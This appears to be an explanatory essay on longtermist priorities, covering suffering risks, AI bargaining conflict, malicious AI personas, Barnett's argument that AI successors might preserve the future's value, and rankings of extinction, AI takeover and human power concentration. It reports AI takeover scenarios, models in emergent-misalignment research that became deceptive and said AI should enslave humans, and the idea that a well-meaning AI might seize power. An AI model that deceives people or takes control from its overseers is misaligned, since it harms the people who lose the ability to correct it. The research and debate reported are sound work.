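One counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb such as maxipok. People can agree that the world government would be a mistake and still think that trying to prevent existential catastrophe usually does more good than trying to improve the distant future directly. Maxipok also covers more than extinction. If most foreseeable forms of lock-in would destroy nearly all of the future's value, they already count as existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi give good reasons to doubt that maxipok is always right, but they don't show that their alternative would lead to better decisions in practice.

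Many people doubt that anyone can improve the distant future on purpose. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), a forum debate about the two aims, one commenter expected most efforts to become almost meaningless within twenty years and asked for examples from twenty years ago that still mattered. Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, added that visions of the future that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably look bad to him now. Most moral views support preventing extinction, and he knew of no other plan for the future with such wide support.

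MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, his term for a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes major decisions thoughtfully. People could work towards this without knowing what the best future looks like. In response to doubts that such work can succeed, he recalled in the symposium that he was once very sceptical about efforts to reduce the risk of AI takeover, and that years of research and new organisations proved him wrong.

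Viatopia also partly addresses the worry that trajectory change is a contest for control. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. Another commenter noted that if utilitarians secured an extra 5% of the universe, everyone else would have 5% less. Viatopia keeps many options open, which is less divisive than claiming a share, but people who want one particular future may still object.

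Survival also comes first in time. If new technologies are most dangerous soon after their invention, it makes sense to concentrate on survival now and improve society later. The main weakness of this argument, which the commenter who made it recognized, is that the danger of extinction and the influence on future values may both be greatest when superintelligence arrives. If lock-in happened then, there might be no later opportunity to improve society.

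### The 2025 debate week

During the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users voted on whether an additional person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures "where we survive". The organisers defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI, so it would count as survival if an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation.

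Under this definition, most work to prevent AI takeover counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who considered AI the most important existential risk, therefore disagreed with putting extinction first. Another voter ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with that priority. Tremlett later clarified that a takeover by AI systems without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction.

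Estimates of the risk differed just as widely. Moorhouse thought the extinction of all intelligent life this century was much less than 1% likely. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a global ban on superintelligence, because he did not think an AI that replaced humanity would count as life that matters morally.

Two people who both wanted more AI safety research could therefore vote on opposite sides, so the vote was poor evidence of how many people put humanity's survival first. The comments are more informative. Several people who favoured work on extinction thought that improving the future might matter more but doubted that anyone could do it. Many on the other side feared that a surviving civilisation would contain enormous suffering, or pointed out how few people were working to prevent it.

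One critic objected that asking whether to prioritize humanity's survival or the quality of its future has little practical use, because few projects clearly serve only one of these aims. This is largely true of AI alignment research, which can serve both. But the objection is weaker for work on space law or the rights of digital minds, so a funder choosing between these and pandemic prevention would still have to compare the two aims.

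## The case for preventing the worst suffering first

Some longtermists fear a future full of suffering more than no future at all, so they give priority to preventing suffering risks, often called s-risks. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define these as risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale, relative to all the future suffering that people could influence. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent such events, especially those that advanced AI might cause.

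A future can contain such an event and still be good overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy beings outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, but there are still about a million billion victims for every person alive today.

### The exchange rate between happiness and suffering

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for the possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on a person's exchange rate, meaning how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose we expect the future to contain 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 should then want humanity to survive, while for someone with an exchange rate of 100, survival makes things worse in expectation.

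In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor calls moral views "downside-focused" if in practice they recommend working mainly to make bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. Views that accept the asymmetry, or give strong priority to the worst off, usually qualify too. If misery counts 100 times as much as happiness, the earlier example of a future with 99% happy lives and 1% miserable ones is slightly bad overall.

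This weighting favours preventing terrible futures over creating excellent ones. Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that space settlement leads to astronomical suffering. If the second future would contain a million times as much suffering as the first, lowering its probability from 10% to 9% would prevent 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning the first into a paradise.

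The case for preventing the worst suffering first depends as much on forecasts as on values. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expect the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. If so, even someone who weighs suffering 1,000 times as heavily as happiness should favour survival. Althaus and Gloor consider that ratio far too high, because such confidence would require an enormous amount of evidence. But they accept that the true ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher.

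### Why preventing extinction may not help

If humanity died out and left no AI behind, nobody from Earth would settle space or cause suffering there. Nobody from Earth could relieve suffering elsewhere either, but Gloor thinks there is probably little within reach, since the universe looks empty. Preventing extinction therefore makes vast suffering more likely, along with vast happiness.

Pandemics and nuclear wars complicate this because survivors might rebuild. Gloor estimates an 80–93% chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay space settlement. He thinks the rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, perhaps because of harsher values or more hostile politics, which gives people who want to reduce suffering a reason to prevent the catastrophe. But he tentatively concludes that the greater chance of space settlement if it is prevented outweighs this benefit.

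Gloor estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would raise the chance of settlement by 10–20%, but this seems to assume that a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, preventing it would make settlement at most about 2% more likely. The benefits would shrink in the same proportion, so pandemic prevention would have only a small effect on suffering risks, whether it increased or reduced them.

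AI differs from other extinction risks because a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone and then settle space itself. Preventing this may also prevent the suffering the AI would later cause. Gloor therefore considers AI safety much more promising than other work to prevent extinction.

Gloor thinks that being unsure about the weighting is a weaker reason than it seems for saving humanity first and letting later generations decide what to do. If wise and compassionate people controlled the future, they would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. The danger is that such people lose control, and saving humanity from a pandemic does little to prevent that.

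### Conflict between AI systems

Powerful AI systems might threaten or fight each other. If one of them cared about human welfare, a rival could threaten to create suffering to win concessions. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how a conflict could start by mistake. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60% of some resource, and neither learns of the other's decision in time. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

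DiGiovanni leads the Center's work on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. An AI could also give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal. If the surrogate goal were to stop anyone from making a certain useless metal disc, a rival would threaten to make discs rather than to torture people, and nobody would be hurt if it carried out the threat.

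These arrangements could encourage aggressive bargaining, because an AI with less to fear from conflict might demand more. Other parties would have reason to take part only if doing so did not raise the demands they faced. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, but worries that people or early AIs might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed every human, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

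According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do about this, then began testing whether current models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out such arrangements. Most work to prevent extinction tries to keep AI under control or give it good aims. Work on bargaining could reduce suffering even if those efforts fail, since misaligned AIs would also gain from avoiding war with each other.

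### Malevolent people and malicious AI

The Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group, distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some other goal from suffering that someone wants to cause, out of sadism or as part of a conflict. A sadistic dictator with advanced AI could cause far more suffering than any past ruler. Careful development might prevent an accident that kills everyone, but it would not stop such a dictator. Preventing deliberate harm requires keeping such people away from powerful AI, for instance through better security at AI companies and checks on anyone's power to command the systems.

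An AI could also become malicious without anyone intending it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In conversations unrelated to coding, some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. In some cases, up to half of the responses were misaligned.

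The Center on Long-Term Risk, which contributed to that research, has since worked on preventing such effects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training data that explicitly asked for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction for testing. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to write in Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards, probably because the instruction already explained the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also reduced the broad misalignment that narrow training can cause, but later work found that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

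The Center's earlier *Measurement Research Agenda*, by Taylor, focused on traits that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflicts. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) also covers spite, sadism and a desire to punish in situations other than conflict. In mid-2026 the Center decided to focus on malevolent personas, which are sets of harmful traits that tend to occur together. If AI ends up misaligned, the Center would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious. Someone concerned only with extinction has little reason to care about that difference if both kinds of AI would kill everyone.

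A chatbot's malicious answers are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power. The Center acknowledges that it has no access to the future systems it worries about and that no single path to catastrophe seems especially likely. It studies how traits develop because the results might be useful in many scenarios.

### Mistreated digital minds

An AI could cause suffering without intending harm. It might get useful work from programs that can feel pain, or simulate evolutionary history in enough detail that the simulated animals suffer. Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a superintelligence's thought processes "mindcrime". Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, but Gloor argues that even a 5% chance would matter greatly when there could be so many of them.

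DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares this danger to factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, even though few people want animals to suffer. Technology made it cheap to produce meat in ways that harmed animals, and most consumers accepted this.

Gloor expects a superintelligence with compassionate goals to give up some efficiency to avoid such harm, for instance by running fewer or less detailed simulations. But an AI that faithfully served people who did not care about digital minds might create as many suffering minds as those people found useful. This is one reason DiGiovanni thinks aligning AI with human intentions is not enough to prevent suffering risks. People would also need to find out which systems can suffer and establish norms against mistreating them. Someone trying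 only to keep humanity alive would not prioritize either task.

### Designs that almost match human values

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, warns of near misses, in which developers get alignment almost right but make a disastrous mistake. In his simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it pursue the worst possible outcome. He considers this a toy case because backup checks should catch such a simple error. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with depression or severe anxiety.

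An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to fill space with human-like minds, happy or miserable. An AI with almost human values might create such minds, and a small error in its values could make them miserable. The risk of this kind of near miss therefore rises at first as developers get closer to human values, and falls only as alignment becomes almost perfect. Nobody knows whether further alignment research would now raise or lower this risk.

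For example, suppose alignment research makes an ordinary failure fifteen percentage points less likely, a complete success with no suffering ten points more likely, and a near miss five points more likely. Expected suffering then falls only if a near miss involves less than three times as much suffering as an ordinary failure. Someone who also gives great weight to the happiness in successful futures could find the research worthwhile even if near misses were much worse than that.

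Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are worse than other failures overall. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid creating minds in the most extreme agony, while one that cared only about paperclips would have no such restraint. He recommends research aimed at preventing near misses over increasing or decreasing alignment research in general.

Gloor thinks early AI designs should not try to capture human values in full. He prefers systems that people can still correct, or a limited AI that keeps the world stable while people work out what to do next. These approaches would also help prevent extinction, but downside-focused people have a stronger reason to insist on them, because by their values an almost aligned AI could be worse than one that is not aligned at all.

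### The pace of AI development

Downside-focused views usually favour slower AI development if people use the extra time well. Gloor recommends gaining more time to think and preventing arms races, in which developers might rush ahead with poorly understood designs. Like Bostrom in *Astronomical Waste*, Gloor thinks the delay itself hardly matters, but weighs it against the quality of the future instead of the chance of survival. On these views, most of the deaths and illnesses that faster AI might prevent would count for less than a small change in the risk of astronomical suffering.

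A delay is worth much less if the research done in the meantime neglects the worst failures. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if it pays little attention to these failures, and strongly positive if it takes great care to avoid them. He also expects people with different values to agree on most safety measures, but thinks their differences could sharpen if developers were short of time. A developer might then have to choose between a design with the best chance of complete success and one that is less likely to fail terribly.

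### Cooperation with people who want humanity to survive

Gloor says that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks, even if survival makes the future worse in expectation. That rules out violence aimed at ending humanity. Althaus and Gloor likewise advise against fighting other people's efforts to secure a long future, and recommend working with them to prevent what could go wrong.

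Their reasons are partly practical. Most people want humanity to continue, and a small movement that opposed them would lose their help. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center noted that many promising technical ways to reduce suffering risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. They also have better options than opposing survival. If 1% of a happy population is suffering, nearly everyone would support helping that 1%, but hardly anyone would support preventing the whole population from existing.

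A practical argument alone would be fragile, because someone might convince themselves that hostility would work in a particular case. Gloor also makes the moral argument that ethics includes duties to respect other people's life goals as well as concern for those who suffer. Those duties would apply even if breaking them seemed likely to reduce suffering.

### How likely vast suffering is

*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) bases the case for preventing the worst suffering first on longtermism, on giving priority to severe suffering, and on the claim that preventing the worst outcomes is the best way to reduce severe suffering. That last claim depends on how likely those outcomes are. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that suffering risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.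 DiGiovanni thinks the worst suffering risks are much less likely than extinction. Both views could be right, since suffering risks range from misery among a small share of a happy population to a universe full of torment.

Althaus and Gloor point out that many unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. Twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one disaster. But if each route had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be one in 50,000, and there is no good evidence for choosing 1% over one in a million.

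They also note that Darwinian evolution, which is indifferent to welfare, produced a great deal of animal suffering. An indifferent AI might also produce a lot of suffering, though it might create happy minds by accident too. Deliberate choices are more likely to produce happiness, because many people would want to create it and very few would want to create suffering. Gloor himself expects futures as bad as his astronomical suffering scenario to be very rare, since most futures with a lot of suffering would probably contain some happiness.

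### Whether anyone can reduce the risk predictably

Even if the risk is substantial, people today may not know which actions would lower it. Like longtermists who focus on extinction, DiGiovanni responds by looking for near-term events with permanent effects, such as the arrival of an AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from changing its goals. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann suggests working on general risk factors instead of detailed scenarios. Inadequate governance, for example, may not cause a disaster by itself but can make one much worse.

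Well-meant measures could still backfire. An AI known never to retaliate might invite more threats, and Tomasik shows how even concern about suffering could be harmful. Suppose an AI is given the goal of reducing suffering, but a sign error in that goal would make it create as much suffering as is physically possible. If the future would contain a millionth of that amount without this AI, then a chance of error above one in a million would mean that giving the AI this goal increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He thinks concern for suffering is probably good, at least among people who study these dangers, but he is less sure about building it into an AI.

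The Center has a research programme on when its own proposals could do harm (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). Some of its researchers have also developed a serious challenge to longtermism. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can set aside consequences when they have no idea which option would be better, and concludes that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Someone who accepts this argument could give suffering a very high weight and still work on reducing animal cruelty or severe illness today.

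### Whether suffering deserves so much weight

Suppose an hour of agony is 1,000 times as bad as an hour of great happiness is good. Then it would take about six weeks of uninterrupted great happiness to make up for one hour of agony. Some people would accept that hour in exchange for much less, which suggests that 1,000 is too high for them. But a trade within one life is different from a trade between lives, because in a future with both happy and miserable people, the miserable ones get nothing in return for their suffering.

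Gloor notes that many people find the worst suffering much stronger than the best happiness. Some think this is an accident of evolution that advanced technology could undo. Others believe that even the greatest happiness would never be as morally urgent as relieving agony. Gloor thinks there is good reason to be uncertain, since nobody has experienced either extreme.

Some versions of negative utilitarianism hold that no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in the most extreme suffering. They imply that it is better for trillions of happy people never to exist than for one more person to be tortured. Giving extreme suffering 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as happiness avoids that conclusion, but the value of humanity's survival then depends on uncertain forecasts of how much of each the future will contain.

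### Why people with ordinary values might support this work

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight still has reason to prevent vast suffering. In a future where 99% of lives have a welfare of 5 and 1% have −5, making the miserable lives as good as the rest would increase total welfare by about 2%. If humanity had an 80% chance of reaching that future, this improvement would be worth as much as raising the chance to about 81.6%.

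Some projects serve both aims. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, an article from the Center, argues that preventing malicious traits in AI would probably reduce both existential risk and suffering risks. For people unsure about the weighting, DiGiovanni adds that severe suffering is bad according to most moral views, even though those views differ on what makes a future good.

Few people work on the problem, so the best opportunities may still be available. The Center hoped to raise only $400,000 for its 2026 budget and reported that a lack of staff was limiting its research on bargaining. A funder with ordinary values could reasonably support some of this work without making it a top priority, especially research on AI conflict that other safety groups are unlikely to do.

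## Whether AI successors would preserve the value of the future

The longtermist case for delaying AI usually assumes that a misaligned takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future. But the AI systems that displaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own. If that civilisation were as good as the one humans would have built, the takeover would not reduce the value of the long-run future.

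### The replacement argument

Barnett, who supports faster AI mainly for its benefits to people alive today, developed this objection in essays published between 2024 and 2026. He first considers an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves Earth almost lifeless. No civilisation from Earth would ever settle space, so Bostrom's argument about lost future lives would apply in full. By contrast, AI systems that wiped out humanity would probably keep running and could settle space themselves. Barnett calls this second case a "catastrophe of replacement".

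Barnett next argues that an impartial utilitarian cares about happiness or satisfied preferences, no matter who has them, and has no basic preference for humans over other beings. The loss of future human lives is therefore not enough to justify delaying AI, because AI lives might take their place. This leaves mainly the harm to people alive at the time, which Barnett weighs against the lives that earlier AI could save.

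*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) concludes that aligning AI with human preferences clearly benefits living people but may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. Barnett thinks that many supporters of long delays to AI want to preserve the human species for its own sake. Someone with that aim might postpone a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist. He grants that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay given a further premise, such as that AIs will lack consciousness, but he thinks advocates rarely defend one.

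The argument doesn't cover every AI catastrophe. Tremlett pointed out to Barnett that people might use AI to make a bioweapon that killed everyone before AI systems could manage without human help. The power plants would then fail, and there would be no AI successors.

Wanting humanity to continue isn't necessarily speciesist either. One critic compared humanity to a couple choosing between having a baby and getting a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would be harmed by never existing, but the couple want the baby. Barnett answered that people save little for distant generations, so their wish for humanity to continue can't be very strong. The critic replied that one person's savings have almost no effect on humanity's survival, so low savings are weak evidence of what people want. This is a good answer, but it defends only the wishes of people alive now and doesn't show that a takeover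 would make the long-run future much worse.

### How much value a takeover would destroy

Let V be the value of a future that humans guide, and let f be the fraction of that value that AI successors would achieve. A takeover then loses (1 − f) × V. The table shows the value of lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point if a human-guided future would last a billion equally good years.

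| f | Long-run effect of a takeover | Value of lowering the chance by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All value lost | 10 million years |
| 0.25 | 75% lost | 7.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 10% lost | 1 million years |
| 1 | No change | None |
| 1.5 | 50% gained | A loss of 5 million years |

If AI successors created more suffering than happiness, f would be negative and a takeover would be worse than an empty universe.

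The longtermist case holds even if f is fairly high. At 0.9, a one-year delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by about one in 100 million. One of Barnett's readers argued that the long-run stakes vanish only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value, which is extremely unlikely. That is correct, but it doesn't show which future is better, and the longtermist case depends on the average value of f. If f is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the stakes are enormous either way, but the expected loss from a takeover is zero.

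That average also depends on how well humans would do. In MacAskill's example, a surviving civilisation achieves only 10% of the best feasible value. AI successors that achieved 5% would have an f of 0.5, and successors that achieved 20% would have an f of 2.

### Whether AI successors would be conscious

Bostrom has warned of a technologically advanced future with nobody to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". If AI successors had no experiences, f would be close to zero on any view that values only experience. On views that value satisfied preferences, AIs without consciousness might still count.

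Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious. He notes that many people believe both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness probably evolved more than once. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could imitate, and not by anything unique to biology. These are reasons to take AI consciousness seriously, but the octopus comparison is much weaker evidence about computers, because octopuses and humans both have evolved nervous systems.

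If AIs had a 70% chance of being conscious, and conscious successors would achieve as much value as humans, f would average 0.7. Barnett objects that AIs might have richer experiences than people. If conscious successors achieved 1.5 times as much value as humans, the average would rise to 1.05, and a takeover would be slightly good for the long-run future. But nobody has evidence that favours a multiplier of 1.5 over one of 0.5.

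Doubts about machine consciousness also apply to a future guided by humans, which might consist mostly of digital minds. If computers can't be conscious, that future would be nearly worthless too, unless people discovered this in time. Barnett expects economic efficiency to determine whether working AIs are conscious, whoever is in control. These doubts therefore count against AI successors only if people would be more likely than AIs to find out which minds are conscious and act on it.

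Even conscious AIs might not have good lives. One reader suggested to Barnett that they might have only brief experiences that begin and end with a task, or bursts of agony that stop when a person gives positive feedback. People could also treat conscious AIs badly. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and producing unaligned systems that threaten humanity. A human-guided future full of mistreated AIs would be worth less, which would raise f.

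### Having welfare and creating it

In an influential 2018 essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an unaligned AI could be morally valuable. He distinguished an AI whose welfare matters from one whose goals would lead to a good future, and *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later took up this distinction. People could owe kindness to a conscious AI without having any reason to let it control the future.

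Christiano thought that people trust AI successors too readily because they compare the AIs to children. He thought corporations were an equally accurate comparison, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that such an AI might enjoy making its profits, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch, in which case achieving even an arbitrary goal would make someone happy.

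An AI safety researcher who commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubted that happiness of this kind would add much value. He expected nearly all value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, because they could produce far more welfare with the same computing power.

For example, suppose a unit of computing power produces 1,000 units of welfare when someone uses it to create the best possible lives, and 1 unit as a side effect of any other use. If humans devote 10% of their computing power to creating good lives, 100 units of it produce 10,090 units of welfare. AI successors that create welfare only as a side effect produce 100, so f is about 0.01. If the successors devote even 1% to creating good lives, f rises to about 0.11, and at 20% it is about 2.

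Barnett argued that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness created for others, so an AI that gave itself intense pleasure would add a lot of value. The researcher answered that selfish beings might not bother to create many others like themselves. Barnett pointed out that this applies to humans too. Alignment might produce a small population of very rich people, which a total utilitarian could consider worse than a vast number of AIs that each had less.

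The answer therefore depends on how much humans would deliberately do to create good lives. Few people are total utilitarians, and Barnett notes that most of the other conscious creatures people create are animals raised for uses such as meat. The researcher expected people to change a lot as they became wiser and received better advice. He also thought a minority of altruists could achieve a lot. If 10% of people wanted to create good lives and the rest mostly wanted status goods, such as land on Earth, the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply. Present behaviour supports Barnett's more pessimistic view of humans, but it is a poor guide to what people would do with superhuman advisers and the resources of galaxies.

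### What AI values might leave out

Another commenter used a toy model to explain why you should expect AI successors to do worse than humans by your own standards. The model has a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including yours. If humans stay in charge and every set they hold gets equal weight, yours gets a thousandth of the weight. If an AI's values are drawn at random from the full million, yours gets a millionth on average, so f is 0.001.

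The result depends on the assumption that an AI draws its values at random. Barnett expects AI values to resemble human ones because developers train AIs largely on human writing. If an AI had an even chance of drawing its values from the human thousand, f would be about 0.5. But Barnett acknowledges that an AI can understand human values without sharing them.

He compares AI successors to future generations, who will also replace everyone alive today and hold different values. Utilitarianism had almost no cultural influence 500 years ago, so a utilitarian shouldn't count on future humans to share it. His critics replied that people today have much more in common with their descendants, through genes and culture, than with AIs. That seems likely for the next few generations but less certain after thousands of years, especially if people alter their own minds.

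AIs might also reach good values by thinking carefully. Forethought published an argument that AIs capable of philosophical reflection would arrive at an upgraded version of human values instead of something alien. Such reflection would raise f if AIs began with roughly human concerns and wanted to improve them. But an AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect for a very long time and only find better ways to make them. Christiano warned that greater intelligence does not necessarily lead to greater goodness.

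### Ignorance and the option to wait

Barnett argues that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so we have no reason to assume it would be worse and should suspend judgment.

Uncertainty about f, the value of a future guided by AI successors relative to one guided by humans, doesn't imply that f averages 1. If there is an even chance that AI successors would create nothing of value, f has to average 2 in the other cases for the overall average to reach 1. That is impossible if a human-guided future would achieve 80% of the best feasible value, because f could then be at most 1.25. If humans would achieve only 10%, f could be as high as 10, and a small chance of excellent successors could make up for a large chance of worthless ones. A longtermist who expects humans to do well therefore has a stronger reason to fear replacement than one who doesn't.

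Keeping humans in control also leaves the choice open. People could study AI minds and later hand over power if that seemed best, but they probably couldn't take it back from a superintelligence. If f is equally likely to be 0 or 2, letting AIs take over now has an expected value of V, the same as keeping humans in charge forever. If people stayed in charge, learned the true value of f, and handed over control only when it was 2, the expected value would be 1.5 × V. This extra value depends on people learning f and being willing to act on it, and a permanent dictatorship might do neither.

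Christiano gave this as his main reason to prefer aligned AI, even over an unaligned AI that would probably turn out well. He still considered such an AI a plausible backup plan. He called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This means f is above 0.9.

As a far-fetched example, Christiano imagined developers simulating Earth until evolution produced a civilisation, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. Its values would come from much the same process that produced ours, so it is hard to see why its future would be worth far less. Overall, he guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about 25% of the value otherwise lost, though he said further thought could move this to 0% or to more than 90%.

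### Takeover as evidence about AI values

The AI systems that would take power by force may be worse than the average AI. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that today's models are kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward them for it, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans. But if an AI seized control, its training must have failed to make it accept human correction, and may also have failed to give it good values.

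Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of having good values. If AIs with good values have a 1% chance of taking over and AIs with bad values have a 10% chance, an AI that does take over has only a 29% chance of having good values. If AIs with good values instead have a 5% chance of taking over, the figure rises to 67%.

The essay favours the milder conclusion, since even an AI with excellent goals might seize power to achieve them. Some commenters were more pessimistic. One argued that takeovers are most likely where alignment is hard, and that an AI's values would also be worse there. Another suggested that the cases people can affect are mostly near failures, in which the AI would keep some human values. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it malicious. This gives some support to the pessimists, because it suggests that bad traits often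 occur together.

This evidence counts only against AIs that take control, not against successors that people chose after long study, so f could be low for a takeover and high for a voluntary handover.

### Postponing AI control or improving it

Even if AI successors would do worse than humans, Barnett wants evidence that a delay would put civilisation on a permanently better path rather than just postpone the loss of human control. But a small chance of lasting human control keeps the stakes high, even after allowing for f. If a delay prevented a takeover in 1% of cases, only 1% of those cases led to permanent human control, and f were 0.5, the delay would still add 50,000 years in expectation.

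A delay could also be valuable even if human control were certain to end, because people could use the time to improve their successors. Raising f from 0.25 to 0.26 would add as much value as ten million years of a human-guided future. The AI safety researcher who debated Barnett thought people should be very excited, on Barnett's own assumptions, about designing a successor with broadly reasonable values and willingly giving it most of humanity's resources. Barnett's argument is therefore a better objection to preserving human control regardless of the consequences than to delaying the transition.

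The improvement would still have to last. If AI systems can copy their goals exactly, better training before they gain power could matter for as long as their civilisation survives. If their values drift, the effects of a careful or careless start would fade. A delay could also lower f if it let less careful developers build the first superintelligence.

### Evidence that could change the estimate

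Evidence about how AI systems process information would help show whether they are conscious, at least on theories that define consciousness in terms of information processing. The systems' reports about their own feelings are less reliable, because developers can train them to seem sympathetic. Christiano feared that an AI with a corporation's goals might become better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster.

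Experiments on how AIs treat others give some evidence about their values. In one study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and people about 37%. In another game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to help each other, while groups of GPT-4o agents stopped cooperating. These models are now old, and they had nothing to gain or lose. Experiments would be more informative if they tested current systems that had real resources and believed nobody could stop them.

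Training methods also matter. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* warns that future AIs may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward completion, with only a small share of training on kindness and honesty. It suggests training coding AIs in simulated companies, where they would have colleagues and customers to treat well. If such training still shaped an AI's choices when it had power over people, that would be a reason to raise f.

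Evidence about people is just as relevant, because f compares AI successors with humans. If very rich people with excellent advice still devoted almost nothing to creating good lives, f could be close to 1 even for AIs that did little good.

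## How each view ranks extinction, AI takeover and human power concentration

Humanity could die out and leave no successor, for instance after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Misaligned AI systems could take permanent control, with or without killing everyone. Another danger is power concentration, in which a small group of humans uses AI to gain lasting, near-total control. People with different moral views rank these outcomes differently, and most of the rankings also depend on facts nobody knows yet.

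### The rankings

The table compares how bad each outcome would be if it happened, whatever its probability. A dagger (†) marks a judgement that depends on an empirical belief.

| Position | Extinction, no successor | AI takeover that kills everyone | AI takeover that spares people | Lasting rule by a few humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | Joint worst | Joint worst | Less bad† | Usually least bad† |
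| Survival-first longtermism | Worst† | Nearly as bad† | Nearly as bad† | Least bad† |
| Trajectory-focused longtermism | Usually worst† | From a small loss to a near-total one† | About the same as if everyone died† | From a small loss to worse than extinction† |
| Suffering-focused | Least bad† | Worse than extinction† | As bad, or worse† | Possibly worst† |

If only existing people count, extinction and an AI takeover that kills everyone are equally bad, because it doesn't matter whether AI systems carry on afterwards. A takeover that doesn't kill everyone is less bad, and how much less depends on how many people die and how the AI treats the rest.

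Rule by a few humans would probably kill fewer people still. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could make most people richer than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers certain to stay in power would also have less reason to torture dissidents. But the profile treats these as weak reassurances and cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. If a regime were cruel enough, living under it could be worse than dying.

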